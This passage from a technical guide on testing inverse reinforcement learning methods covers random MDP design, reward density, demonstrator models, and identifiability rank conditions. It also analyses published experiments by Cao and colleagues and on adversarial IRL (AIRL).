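The tester also has to decide whether to tell the method which kind of reward it is. A method that searches only among state-only rewards has already ruled out most of the alternatives. This restriction is fair if it would also hold in the intended application. But if the demonstrator there also cares about its actions, for example because some take more effort, success with state-only rewards is weak evidence that the method will work there.

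### Sparse and dense rewards

Kozuno and colleagues give every state a reward, as does *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024), which draws each reward from between 0 and 100. Geist and colleagues reward only a tenth of the states, each with a number between 1 and 2. At the extreme, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) rewards a single goal state. Each of its problems has 25 states, 4 actions and 4 next states per action. The program calculates how well an optimal agent would do with each possible goal state and picks the one where it would do worst.

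Sparse rewards are realistic for many tasks, in which most situations are neither good nor bad in themselves. But they favour methods that assume sparsity, such as Ng and Russell's penalised method. They also make a partly correct answer easy to find. In Geist and colleagues' problems, a reward of zero everywhere matches the true reward in 90% of the states.

An experiment by Šošić and colleagues shows how much the density of rewarded states can change a comparison of methods. They drew random MDPs with 100 states and 10 actions, gave some randomly chosen states a reward between 0 and 1, and varied how many states they rewarded. They ran each setting 100 times. One of the methods they compared, Bayesian nonparametric IRL (BNIRL), explains behaviour as the pursuit of subgoals, each a single rewarded state. Another, their own extension ddBNIRL-S, tends to give nearby states the same subgoal.

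When few states carried a reward, BNIRL and ddBNIRL-S both clearly beat older methods, including maximum-entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. As rewards became denser, BNIRL's results worsened drastically and it fell in the ranking, while ddBNIRL-S stayed first. A tester who had tried only sparse rewards would have overrated BNIRL. Šošić and colleagues scored each method by how much value its policy lost compared with the optimal one, so their experiment measures imitation and does not show how density affects recovery of the reward itself.

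A dense reward with no pattern is the safer choice for a first test. A second run with sparse rewards then shows how much the result depends on density.

Goals that end the task can cause a further difficulty. Adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent collects the constant forever. If the task ends at the goal, a large positive constant makes the agent put off reaching it. A tester who wants to score rewards that differ only by a constant as equivalent should therefore let the process continue after the goal, for example by treating the goal as an ordinary state.

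### A strictly optimal or a soft-optimal demonstrator

A method can recover a reward similar to the true one even from a strictly optimal demonstrator, but it has to rely on its own assumptions where the behaviour doesn't determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) tests a method on such a demonstrator in a grid of 256 squares. The recovered reward has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 would mean that the two are proportional. The best action under the recovered reward matches the demonstrator's in 94% of squares, or all but about 15. The policy alone cannot show whether the remaining error in the reward comes from the algorithm or from missing information.

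With a soft-optimal demonstrator, the tester can tell these apart by working out from theory exactly which rewards fit. This demonstrator is the natural choice for testing exact recovery if the method assumes the same decision rule.

Šošić and colleagues compromise by using a demonstrator that takes the optimal action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the others at random. This makes the recordings look more human, but the size of the rewards cannot be inferred from how often the demonstrator errs. The rule also does not fit the soft-optimal model, so a poor score could come from that mismatch.

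### The exact policy or sampled trajectories

Supplying the demonstrator's exact policy removes sampling error. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) does this in its simulations, which use small deterministic problems and assume the policy is fully known in every state the demonstrator visits, so that the method's exact output can be examined instead of an estimate.

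Trajectories are closer than a full policy to what an observer would have in practice. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner picks transition probabilities from a fixed set in each round and receives a batch of trajectories that a soft-optimal demonstrator generates under them, but never the demonstrator's policy.

The amount of data a method needs depends heavily on the choice of transitions. If a demonstrator has two roughly equally likely actions in a state, the estimated log odds between them have a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits to that state. In the dense problem with 100 states and state-only rewards, the log odds are typically about 0.04. Reducing the error to that size takes about 3,000 visits to each state, or 300,000 steps if the visits are evenly spread. In a Garnet with two next states and the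 same spread of values, about 45 visits per state are enough.

It makes sense to test the method on the demonstrator's exact policy first, and on trajectories only if it passes. Repeating the test with longer and longer trajectories then shows how quickly the result approaches the one for the exact policy.

### Discount factor and temperature

At a discount factor of zero, the demonstrator considers only immediate reward. A state-action reward is then easy to infer from behaviour within each state, but a state-only reward has no effect on behaviour. Higher discount factors make the test harder for state-action rewards, because the method must separate immediate reward from more future value.

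Most published random MDPs use a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. Kozuno and colleagues and Šošić and colleagues use 0.9, Cao and colleagues use 0.95 for their first demonstrator, and Geist and colleagues use 0.99. The main drawback of a high discount factor is longer computing time. Reducing the error in the value function by a factor of a million takes about 130 passes at 0.9 and about 1,400 at 0.99.

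The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Cao and colleagues set the temperature to 1. If a tester combined that temperature with state rewards between 0 and 100, in a Garnet with 100 states and two next states per action, the action values would typically differ by about 30. The demonstrator would then take the worse of two such actions about once in ten trillion choices, too rarely to appear in any recording, so it would in practice be strictly optimal. If the temperature is too high, all actions become almost equally likely and sampling error hides the differences.

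A temperature close to the typical difference between action values avoids both extremes. The tester can calculate that difference after sampling the problem and adjust the temperature before generating any data.

### Random seeds and the method's starting point

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed always produces the same draws. A test uses random numbers for at least two purposes, generating the problem and choosing the reward from which the method starts its search.

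Cao and colleagues generate one problem and run their method from six starting points. This shows whether the search ends in the same place each time, but gives little evidence of how the method performs on other problems. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses 100 seeds for its random problems with 18 states and five actions, and Geist and colleagues generate 100 Garnets. If a method succeeds on 100 out of 100 independent problems, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3% of problems drawn in the same way. If it succeeds on six out of six, the failure rate could be up to 39% at the same confidence level.

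The starting point matters because the final reward can keep its starting values wherever the data do not determine them. If the starting point resembles the true reward, the method then gets a good score that partly reflects those values rather than what it learned from the data.

In the worst case, a programming mistake makes the starting reward identical to the true reward. This can happen if the program resets the random generator to the same seed before drawing the starting reward. The starting reward then already fits the policy perfectly, so the method does not need to change it. Using a separate random stream for each purpose prevents this.

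Cao and colleagues draw their starting points from the same distribution as the true model. Even if the draws are independent, the starting points then have the right average and spread, which a method would not normally know. A tester can find out whether this matters by adding one start at zero and another on a much larger scale. The tester can also check whether the recovered rewards differ from one another by more than a constant.

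### What to report

With the following details, a reader can repeat the test and judge how hard it was:

- the number of states and actions, and the branching factor if the problem is a Garnet
- the exact procedure for drawing each row of transition probabilities, including any added self-loops and any rule for discarding problems
- whether the reward depends on the action, what share of its entries are non-zero, and the distribution they come from
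- what the method knows in advance about the form of the reward
- the discount factor and the temperature, and whether the method receives their true values
- the typical difference between action values in the same state, divided by the temperature
- the demonstrator's decision rule, and how precisely the tester computed its policy
- whether the method receives the exact policy or trajectories, with the number, length and starting states of any trajectories
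- the number of independently drawn problems, and separately the number of starting points for each
- the distribution of the starting points, and whether their random numbers are independent of those behind the true reward
- the results of every run, including runs in which the search failed to reproduce the policy

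## Working out beforehand whether the reward can be recovered

Before running any method, the tester can calculate whether a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to a constant. The answer depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what the tester assumes about the form of the reward, but not on the reward itself. If rewards that differ by more than a constant produce the same policy, a method that returns the wrong one of them has not failed.

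### One demonstrator and a state-only reward

Suppose the true reward depends only on the state. The formula in Cao and colleagues' first theorem must then give the same reward for every action:

$$r(s) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s).$$

Choose one action $a_0$ as a reference and subtract its equation from that of each other action. The terms $r(s)$ and $v(s)$ cancel, which leaves

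$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,a_0)\big]\,v(s').$$

The observer knows the left side from the policy. The right side is the difference the action makes to the discounted value of the next state, in which only the values $v$ are unknown.

Write $T_a$ for the transition matrix of action $a$, and stack the differences between the actions' matrices:

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}T_{a_1}-T_{a_0}\\ \vdots\\ T_{a_{k-1}}-T_{a_0}\end{pmatrix}.$$

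With $n$ states and $k$ actions, $D$ has $n(k-1)$ rows and $n$ columns. Its rank is the number of linearly independent rows, which is the number of independent facts that the policy provides about the values. The rank can never reach $n$, because each row adds up to zero and so adding the same number to every value makes no difference. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if

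$$\operatorname{rank} D = |S|-1 .$$

If the rank is that high, the equations determine the values up to a constant, and the theorem's formula then gives the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, there is a list of numbers $w$, not all equal, for which $Dw=0$. Adding $w$ to the values leaves the policy unchanged and changes the reward by $w-\gamma T_{a_0}w$. This change varies between states, because it is at least $(1-\gamma)\max w$ in the state where $w$ is largest and at most $(1-\gamma)\min w$ where $w$ is smallest.

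*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) expresses the same condition in terms of potential shaping. Shaping with any non-constant potential must make the reward depend on the action. The discount factor must also be above zero, because at zero a state-only reward has no effect on behaviour. Cao and colleagues' statement of the condition includes zero.

In the two-state problem, with "stay" as the reference action,

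$$D = T_{\text{move}}-T_{\text{stay}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the rank is 1, as required. The demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.622, so in state A the log odds of moving are 0.5. The equation for A is therefore $0.5 = 0.5\,[v(B)-v(A)]$, and the value difference is 1. Putting this into the theorem's formula for "stay" gives

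$$r(B)-r(A)=\log\frac{0.622}{0.378}+(1-0.5)\times 1 = 0.5+0.5=1,$$

which is the true difference. If both actions had the same effect, $D$ would contain only zeros and its rank would be 0. The demonstrator would then choose each action half the time, whatever the rewards of the two states, and an observer would learn nothing.

The equations also show whether any state-only reward fits the policy. With ten states and five actions, there are 40 equations for nine value differences, and for most policies they have no solution. For example, a demonstrator in the two-state problem might head for B with probability 0.622 from A but 0.7 from B. The first probability implies a value difference of 1 and the second a difference of 1.69, so the demonstrator's reward must depend on the action. When the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution, which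 keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

Dense random problems pass the rank test with probability one if they have at least two actions and the tester draws every row independently. Garnets can fail it. If no action leads to a state, that state's column in $D$ is all zeros. The demonstrator can never choose to go there, so the state's reward affects none of its choices. Supplying the exact policy shows what the demonstrator does in such a state, but does not reveal the state's reward.

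More than 80% of Garnets with 100 states, two actions and two possible next states per action contain at least one state of this kind. With five actions, fewer than 1% do. A tester who wants a small branching factor should therefore use more than two actions and check the rank of every problem.

### Linked states

An older condition can be checked with only a diagram of the possible transitions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds if every pair of states is linked.

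Fu and colleagues start from potential shaping. If the true reward and the recovered reward both depend only on the state, the potential of the next state must not vary with the action. They conclude that all possible next states of a given state have the same potential. Links between states then extend this equality to every state, so the potential is constant and the recovered reward is correct up to a constant.

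The argument works if transitions are deterministic, because each action then leads to a single state. If transitions are random, only the average potential of the next state has to be equal across actions, and the potentials of individual next states can still differ. Cao and colleagues give a counterexample with one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but the demonstrator has no choices to make, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

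The condition can also fail with two actions. Paul Rolland and colleagues use an example with three states for another purpose in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Subtracting the second action's transition matrix from the first's gives

$$T_1-T_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.2&0\\-0.4&0.4&0\\-0.4&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first state can lead to all three, so all states are linked. But the rank of the difference is 1, not 2, because the demonstrator's choice of action never affects the probability of reaching the third state. That probability is 0.3 from the first state, 0.2 from the second and 0.5 from the third. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding any multiple of (−0.27, −0.18, 0.55) to the three states' rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

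Cao and colleagues correct the condition by adding a requirement. Links between all states are sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if every state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states. The second case is rare in Garnets. With 100 states, five actions and two next states per action, a state usually has about ten possible next states but only five actions. Such a problem can still pass the rank test because $D$ combines information from all states.

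Links are necessary, although they are not sufficient. Suppose an agent alternates between home and work at each step and chooses only which room to enter, so no state leads to both a room at home and a room at work. Adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every reward at work leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell which place it prefers.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a problem can meet their condition if the designer lets the agent stay in its current state. This helps if staying is a separate action. If every action instead has the same small chance of leaving the agent where it is, all states become linked, but that chance cancels when the tester subtracts one transition matrix from another, so the rank of $D$ stays the same. The 0.001 self-loops that prevent fixed cycles in some Garnets therefore do not make the reward easier to identify.

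### Two demonstrators and a state-action reward

If the reward can depend on the action, one policy always leaves one free number per state. A second demonstrator with the same reward but different transition probabilities, or a different discount factor, can remove this freedom. Each demonstrator has its own value function, and the theorem's formula must give the same reward for both:

$$\lambda\log\pi^1(a|\cdot)+(I-\gamma_1T^1_a)\,v^1=\lambda\log\pi^2(a|\cdot)+(I-\gamma_2T^2_a)\,v^2 .$$

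Moving the unknown values to one side and stacking the equations for all actions gives a linear system:

$$\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&-(I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1})\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&-(I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k})\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}v^1\\v^2\end{pmatrix}=\lambda\begin{pmatrix}\log\pi^2(a_1|\cdot)-\log\pi^1(a_1|\cdot)\\ \vdots\\ \log\pi^2(a_k|\cdot)-\log\pi^1(a_k|\cdot)\end{pmatrix}.$$

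The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value. Adding $c$ to every reward raises the first demonstrator's values by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and the second's by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$. The two changes cancel in every equation, so the rank is at most $2|S|-1$. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S|-1$.

Cao and colleagues had already shown that an equivalent condition, which is harder to check, is sufficient. It requires that whenever two functions of the state, $w^1$ and $w^2$, satisfy $(I-\gamma_1T^1_a)w^1=(I-\gamma_2T^2_a)w^2$ for every action $a$, at least one of them is constant. Rolland and colleagues restated this as a rank condition, which standard software can check, and proved that it is also necessary.

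With only one action, the matrix has $|S|$ rows, too few for the required rank, but two actions can be enough. If two demonstrators still leave the reward ambiguous, the tester can add more, each with another block of equations. The required rank for $m$ demonstrators is $m|S|-1$. If the state includes an exogenous variable such as the weather, no number of demonstrators is enough.

The condition becomes simpler if the two demonstrators share the same transition probabilities and differ only in their discount factors. Any remaining ambiguity must then satisfy

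$$w^1-w^2=T_a(\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2)\quad\text{for every action } a .$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so neither does the right side. Every difference $T_a-T_{a_0}$ therefore maps $\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2$ to zero. If $\operatorname{rank}D=|S|-1$, then $\gamma_1w^1-\gamma_2w^2$ must be constant. It follows that $w^1-w^2$ is constant too, and since the discount factors differ, so are $w^1$ and $w^2$. The rank condition that suffices to recover a state-only reward from one demonstrator therefore also suffices to recover a state-action reward from two demonstrators with different discount factors.

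The two-state problem passes this test. Suppose the second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The four rewards that fitted the first demonstrator's policy now predict different behaviour:

| Reward | Probability of heading for B at $\gamma=0.5$ | At $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.622 | 0.690 |
| Log-probability reward | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Journey reward | 0.622 | 0.550 |
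| Reversed reward | 0.622 | 0.332 |

Under the true reward, the advantage of heading for B comes only later, so a more patient demonstrator goes there more often. Under the journey reward, the advantage is immediate and B is the worse place to be afterwards, so a more patient demonstrator goes there less often.

### Rewards built from known features

A tester can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The unknowns are then the $d$ weights and the value of each state. Any remaining ambiguity must come from a potential whose effect on the reward is also a weighted sum of the features.

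For two demonstrators, Rolland and colleagues add the equations that relate the features to the first demonstrator's values. The features must be linearly independent. If some combination of them gives the same reward everywhere, the required rank is $2|S|+d-1$, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant. If no combination does, a rank of $2|S|+d$ is enough to recover the reward exactly.

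The same reasoning applies to one demonstrator, with $|S|$ in place of $2|S|$. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature per state. In the two-state problem, a single feature that equals 1 in B and 0 in A gives a rank of 3, which is $|S|+d$. Solving the equations then gives a weight of exactly 1.

The exact level comes from the assumption that the reward in A is zero, not from the behaviour. If the true rewards were 5 and 6, the demonstrator would behave the same way and the calculation would still return 0 and 1. A test of a method that uses features should therefore state whether the true reward is a combination of those features.

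Rawat and Rust describe another assumption that determines the reward exactly, namely that the observer knows a policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state. Fixing a reference action's reward at zero is a special case, in which the policy always takes that action. No such policy exists in the two-state problem, because both actions earn 1 in state B.

### A fixed number of steps

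A single demonstrator with a deadline can reveal a state-action reward. Its policy changes as the deadline approaches, even though its reward does not, so observing it at different times is like observing several demonstrators.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state problem has two steps left and receives nothing after the last one. At the last step it considers only immediate reward, which is the same for both actions, so it chooses each half the time. One step earlier it heads for B with probability 0.622. Its choices at the last step show that the reward does not depend on the action, and its choices one step earlier show that being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. Under the journey reward, the demonstrator would move from A to B at the last step 73% of the time rather than half the time.

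Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the reward in deterministic problems. Cao and colleagues extended them to random transitions and to any known final reward. Each possible sequence of actions from the starting state gives a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state. If every state is a possible final decision point, the demonstrator's policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when $|S|$ of these lists are linearly independent. In the two-step example, starting from A, staying gives (1.5, 0) and moving gives (1, 0.5), which are independent.

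For deterministic problems, Cao and colleagues also show how long a horizon is sufficient. If the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough. If it cannot stay, the sufficient horizon depends on the lengths of the loops through the starting state. In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops through A take two and three steps, and a horizon of seven is enough.

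Listing every sequence of actions soon becomes impractical, since four actions and 15 steps give about 270 million sequences that matter. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Learning True Objectives* by treating the reward and the value of each state at each step as the unknowns in one linear system. For 25 states, four actions and 15 steps, the matrix has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns. The tester finds every change to the unknowns that leaves the policies the same, and checks how these changes affect the reward. If they only add a constant to the reward, the observer can recover it up to a constant.

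Shehab and colleagues applied this test to a five-by-five grid in which an action succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves the agent at random to a neighbouring square or leaves it in place. The grid passed from every starting square, but it failed when they removed the chance of staying in place. This is probably because, if the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move then takes the agent to a square of the other colour, so its choices never affect how much time it spends on each colour.

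They also tried a wall that forces the agent up the left-hand column from its starting corner. The test failed again because the agent has no real choice until it passes the wall, so the rewards in that column remained ambiguous.

Shehab and colleagues solved the problem in all four layouts they tried by assuming that the reward depended only on the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. The policies determined the reward exactly in three layouts and up to a constant in the fourth, because there a combination of the two distances was the same everywhere. On this grid, that happens only when the two landmarks are in opposite corners, so that the distances from any cell add up to eight steps.

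These results hold only if the reward stays the same. If it could change at every step, each state would have a separate free number at each step, and the deadline would not help recover the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change only occasionally. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new period.

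The algorithm always finds an explanation with the fewest possible changes, and it runs in polynomial time. But that explanation may not contain the true rewards. If a period is too short to determine its reward, the algorithm picks any reward that fits. The resulting error in the values can distort the rewards it infers for earlier periods.

### Why a high enough rank may not help with noisy data

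The rank shows whether the demonstrator's actions have different effects, but not how large the differences are. Suppose each action in the two-state problem leads to its intended destination only 50.5% of the time, and to the other state otherwise. The demonstrator's choice then changes the probability of reaching B by 0.01. The rank of $D$ and the value difference are both still 1, but the log odds of choosing the action intended to reach B fall from 0.5 to 0.005, so the demonstrator chooses it 50.1% of the time.

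To find the value difference, the observer must now multiply the log odds by 200 instead of 2, which multiplies the sampling error by the same factor. Estimating the value difference with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 16 million observed choices instead of 1,700.

Singular values measure this problem. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in certain directions. The smallest singular value of $D$ is always zero, because $D$ turns every constant vector into zero. The rank is $|S|-1$ if the second smallest, $\sigma$, is above zero. If the errors in the log odds form a vector of length $e$, the error in the estimated values (ignoring the constant) can be as large as

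$$\frac{\lambda\, e}{\gamma\,\sigma}.$$

In the original two-state problem $\sigma$ is 2, and in the noisy version it is 0.02.

Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, and say the check also applies to state-only rewards. The ratio is informative for two demonstrators, but it can mislead when the tester applies it to $D$. In the noisy two-state problem, the largest and second smallest singular values are both 0.02, so the ratio is 1, the best possible value, even though the data are almost useless. A tester should therefore report $\sigma$ itself.

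Extra actions can help a great deal even when two already give the required rank. For a dense problem with 100 states, standard estimates for large random matrices give a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.1 with five actions but only around 0.001 with two. In the worst case, the same error in the log odds therefore causes an error in the values about a hundred times larger with two actions than with five.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that errors in the estimated policy carry over into the recovered reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay give a bound on those errors. If an action has probability of at least $\alpha$ and the observer sees $N$ independent choices in that state, then with confidence $\delta$ the error in the logarithm of its estimated probability is at most

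$$\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha-\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{1-\delta}} ,$$

provided that $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\alpha$. For an action with probability 0.378, 1,000 visits limit the error to about 0.13 with 95% confidence. For an action with probability 0.02, the bound gives no guarantee until the observer has seen about 4,600 visits.

Their experiment shows how much data this can require. They used a five-by-five grid, 50 steps, and ten random rewards that each changed five times. Their algorithm found all five changes when given either the exact policy or eight million trajectories. With one million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only about one. They set the confidence at 99.99%, which makes the algorithm more likely to treat a real change as noise. A lower setting might need less data, but would risk finding changes that never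 happened.

Noise in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank of $D$ look higher than it is. Suppose two actions both lead to B exactly half the time, but in 100 trials of each, one leads there 52 times and the other 47 times. The estimated matrices differ, so the estimated $D$ has rank 1, although the true rank is 0.

Rolland and colleagues provide a safeguard for the test with two demonstrators. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any estimated transition matrix, measured by how far it can stretch a vector of length 1. The true matrices meet the rank condition if the second smallest singular value of the estimated system satisfies

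$$\sigma>\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

They call $\sigma$ an eigenvalue in the theorem, but their proof uses singular values, which also exist for non-square matrices. The result holds because an error in a matrix cannot change any singular value by more than the size of the error. By the same argument, a single demonstrator's $D$ passes if its estimated $\sigma$ is above $2\varepsilon\sqrt{|A|-1}$.

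The number of samples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. With ten states, five actions, discount factors of at most 0.9 and an estimated $\sigma$ of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.035. Rolland and colleagues' bound guarantees this with 95% confidence after about 280,000 sampled transitions for each action in each environment. The bound is cautious, so fewer samples may be enough in practice. A tester who generated the problem knows the transition probabilities exactly and can check the rank without sampling.

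## Running the test with one demonstrator

Two published experiments run the whole test with a single demonstrator. Cao and colleagues chose a problem in which the policy does not determine the reward, and got an almost perfect fit with the wrong reward. Fu and colleagues had earlier tested a method that can recover the true reward, but only if it assumes that the reward depends on the state alone.

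### A matching policy with the wrong reward

Cao and colleagues generated one random problem with ten states, five actions and a separate reward for each of the 50 state-action pairs. The discount factor was 0.95 and the temperature was 1. They gave the method the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error.

The method searches for a reward $R$ and a value function $v$ at the same time, by minimising

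$$L(R,v)=\sum_{s,a}\Big[\pi(a|s)-\exp\!\Big(R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)\Big)\Big]^2 .$$

The exponential is the probability that a soft-optimal agent would take action $a$ if $R$ were its reward and $v$ its value function. The program treats $v$ as an unknown, so it does not have to solve the decision problem again at every step. If the loss reaches zero, $R$ and $v$ satisfy the formula in Cao and colleagues' first theorem, so $v$ is the value function for $R$.

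They minimised the loss with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, taking 2,000 steps from each of six random starting points. The loss soon fell close to zero. The action probabilities under the recovered reward differed from the demonstrator's by about one part in ten thousand, but the recovered reward and value function were both wrong.

The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, so with ten states the loss is flat in ten directions. Plain gradient descent would never move along these directions, so ten combinations of the unknowns would keep their random starting values. Adam can drift along them because it scales the step for each unknown separately, but the drift has no tendency towards the true reward, so running it for longer would not help.

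Later work has mostly accepted this ambiguity. One response is to pick a single reward by a stated rule. Denis Belomestny and co-authors do this in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, using a least-squares criterion that gives more weight to the states and actions the demonstrator visits most. They describe the result as a representative of all the rewards that fit, which need not be the true one. A tester should therefore compare such a method's output with the representative calculated from the exact policy, because comparing it with the true reward would count the choice of representative as an error.

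Another response is to ask only questions that have the same answer for every reward that fits. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the true reward for comparing two policies in the same environment. In the two-state problem, for example, an agent that starts in A can always head for B or always stay in A. Heading for B earns 1 more in total discounted reward under the true, log-probability, journey and reversed rewards. Shaping adds the same amount to both totals, so it cancels, but it generally doesn't cancel once the transition probabilities change.

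### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning separates reward from shaping

The method that Fu and colleagues tested, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator and not from the learner:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a|s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}} .$$

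Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy and $f$ is a score that the discriminator learns. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust $f$ so that $D$ is higher for the demonstrator's transitions and lower for the learner's.
3. Set the learner's reward to $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a|s)$.
4. Improve the learner's policy on this reward.

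The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the policy, so the learner maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1. If the learner acts exactly like the demonstrator, the best possible discriminator gives every transition a probability of one half. That requires $f=\log\pi(a|s)$, which equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the advantage of the action. This $f$ is also the log-probability reward, which can fail once the environment changes.

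Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The first part, $g$, is the estimated reward. The rest has the form of potential shaping, so it can account for future value without changing which policy is soft-optimal.

In the two-state problem, $g$ can equal the true reward and $h$ the true value function. The score for moving from A to B is then $0+0.5\times2.948-1.948=-0.474$, the logarithm of 0.622, the demonstrator's probability of making that move. The score for staying in A is $-0.974$, the logarithm of 0.378. But if $g$ may also depend on the action, setting $h$ to zero and $g$ to the log-probability fits equally well, so the split separates reward from shaping only if $g$ is restricted.

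### The test with 16 states

Fu and colleagues tried both versions on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent always started in state 1. It earned a reward of 1 for any action in state 0 and nothing elsewhere. They updated the learner's policy by soft value iteration, the exact calculation that also produces a soft-optimal demonstrator.

The method recovered the true reward up to a constant with a state-only $g$, but returned a shaped advantage function with a state-action $g$. Fu and colleagues then drew a new transition matrix and trained a policy on each recovered reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

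The second result follows from requiring $f$ to equal $\log\pi(a|s)$ for every possible next state. Since $\log\pi(a|s)$ does not depend on the next state, $h$ must be the same for all states that an action can lead to. In a densely connected problem this makes $h$ constant, so $g$ must equal the advantage plus a constant.

An agent trained on the advantage repeats the demonstrator's policy in any environment. Its reward for each action is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking that action, and the exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state. The value function is therefore zero everywhere, whatever the transition probabilities, and the agent takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did. If "stay" and "move" swapped effects in the two-state problem, an agent trained on the true reward would still head for B 62% of the time, but one trained on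 the advantage would head for A 62% of the time. In a newly drawn random problem, the demonstrator's policy is unrelated to which actions are good, so the agent does about as well as it would by choosing at random.

Fu and colleagues also included transitions from the previous 20 rounds when they trained the discriminator. This matters for transfer because the discriminator can otherwise lose information that it gave to earlier versions of the learner, which makes the final reward hard to use for training a new policy from scratch.

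### Why the state-only version could succeed

Fu and colleagues' proof that AIRL recovers a state-only reward assumes deterministic transitions and linked states, but their test used random transitions. AIRL then usually can't reach the solution described in the proof, where $f$ equals the log probability of the demonstrator's action. With a state-only $g$, $f$ depends only on the current and next states, so it can't equal two different log probabilities when two actions can lead from the same state to the same next state.

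The rank condition gives a better explanation. Because $h$ only shapes the reward, the learner's policy is soft-optimal for $g$. If that policy matches the demonstrator's, $g$ is a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. When the rank condition holds, as it does with probability one in dense random problems, the only such rewards are the true reward and those that differ from it by a constant.

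This shows that there was only one right answer, but not that adversarial training would find it. Suppose each action in the two-state problem reaches its intended destination 75% of the time. The demonstrator then chooses the action aimed at B 56% of the time. If the learner already has this policy, the discriminator that minimises the classification loss sets the difference between $g(B)$ and $g(A)$ to about 0.25, although the true difference is 1. Either action can lead to B, so the score for reaching B has to average over both actions, and that average varies less than the log-probabilities do. Training the learner on this $g$ would move it away from the demonstrator's policy.

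Fu and colleagues describe $f$ in random environments as an estimate of the advantage from a single sampled next state. In a small test, the tester knows the transition probabilities and can use the average instead:

$$f(s,a)=g(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

The true reward and value function now give exactly the right score for every action, and the discriminator can reach one half everywhere.

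Fu and colleagues' success is therefore good evidence that restricting rewards to depend only on the state matters, but weaker evidence that AIRL finds the exact reward in random environments. They compared the recovered and true rewards as colour maps after aligning their means, and gave no numerical error. A single rewarded state is easy to recognise in a colour map even if its estimated reward is somewhat too small.

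### Later analyses of the adversarial method

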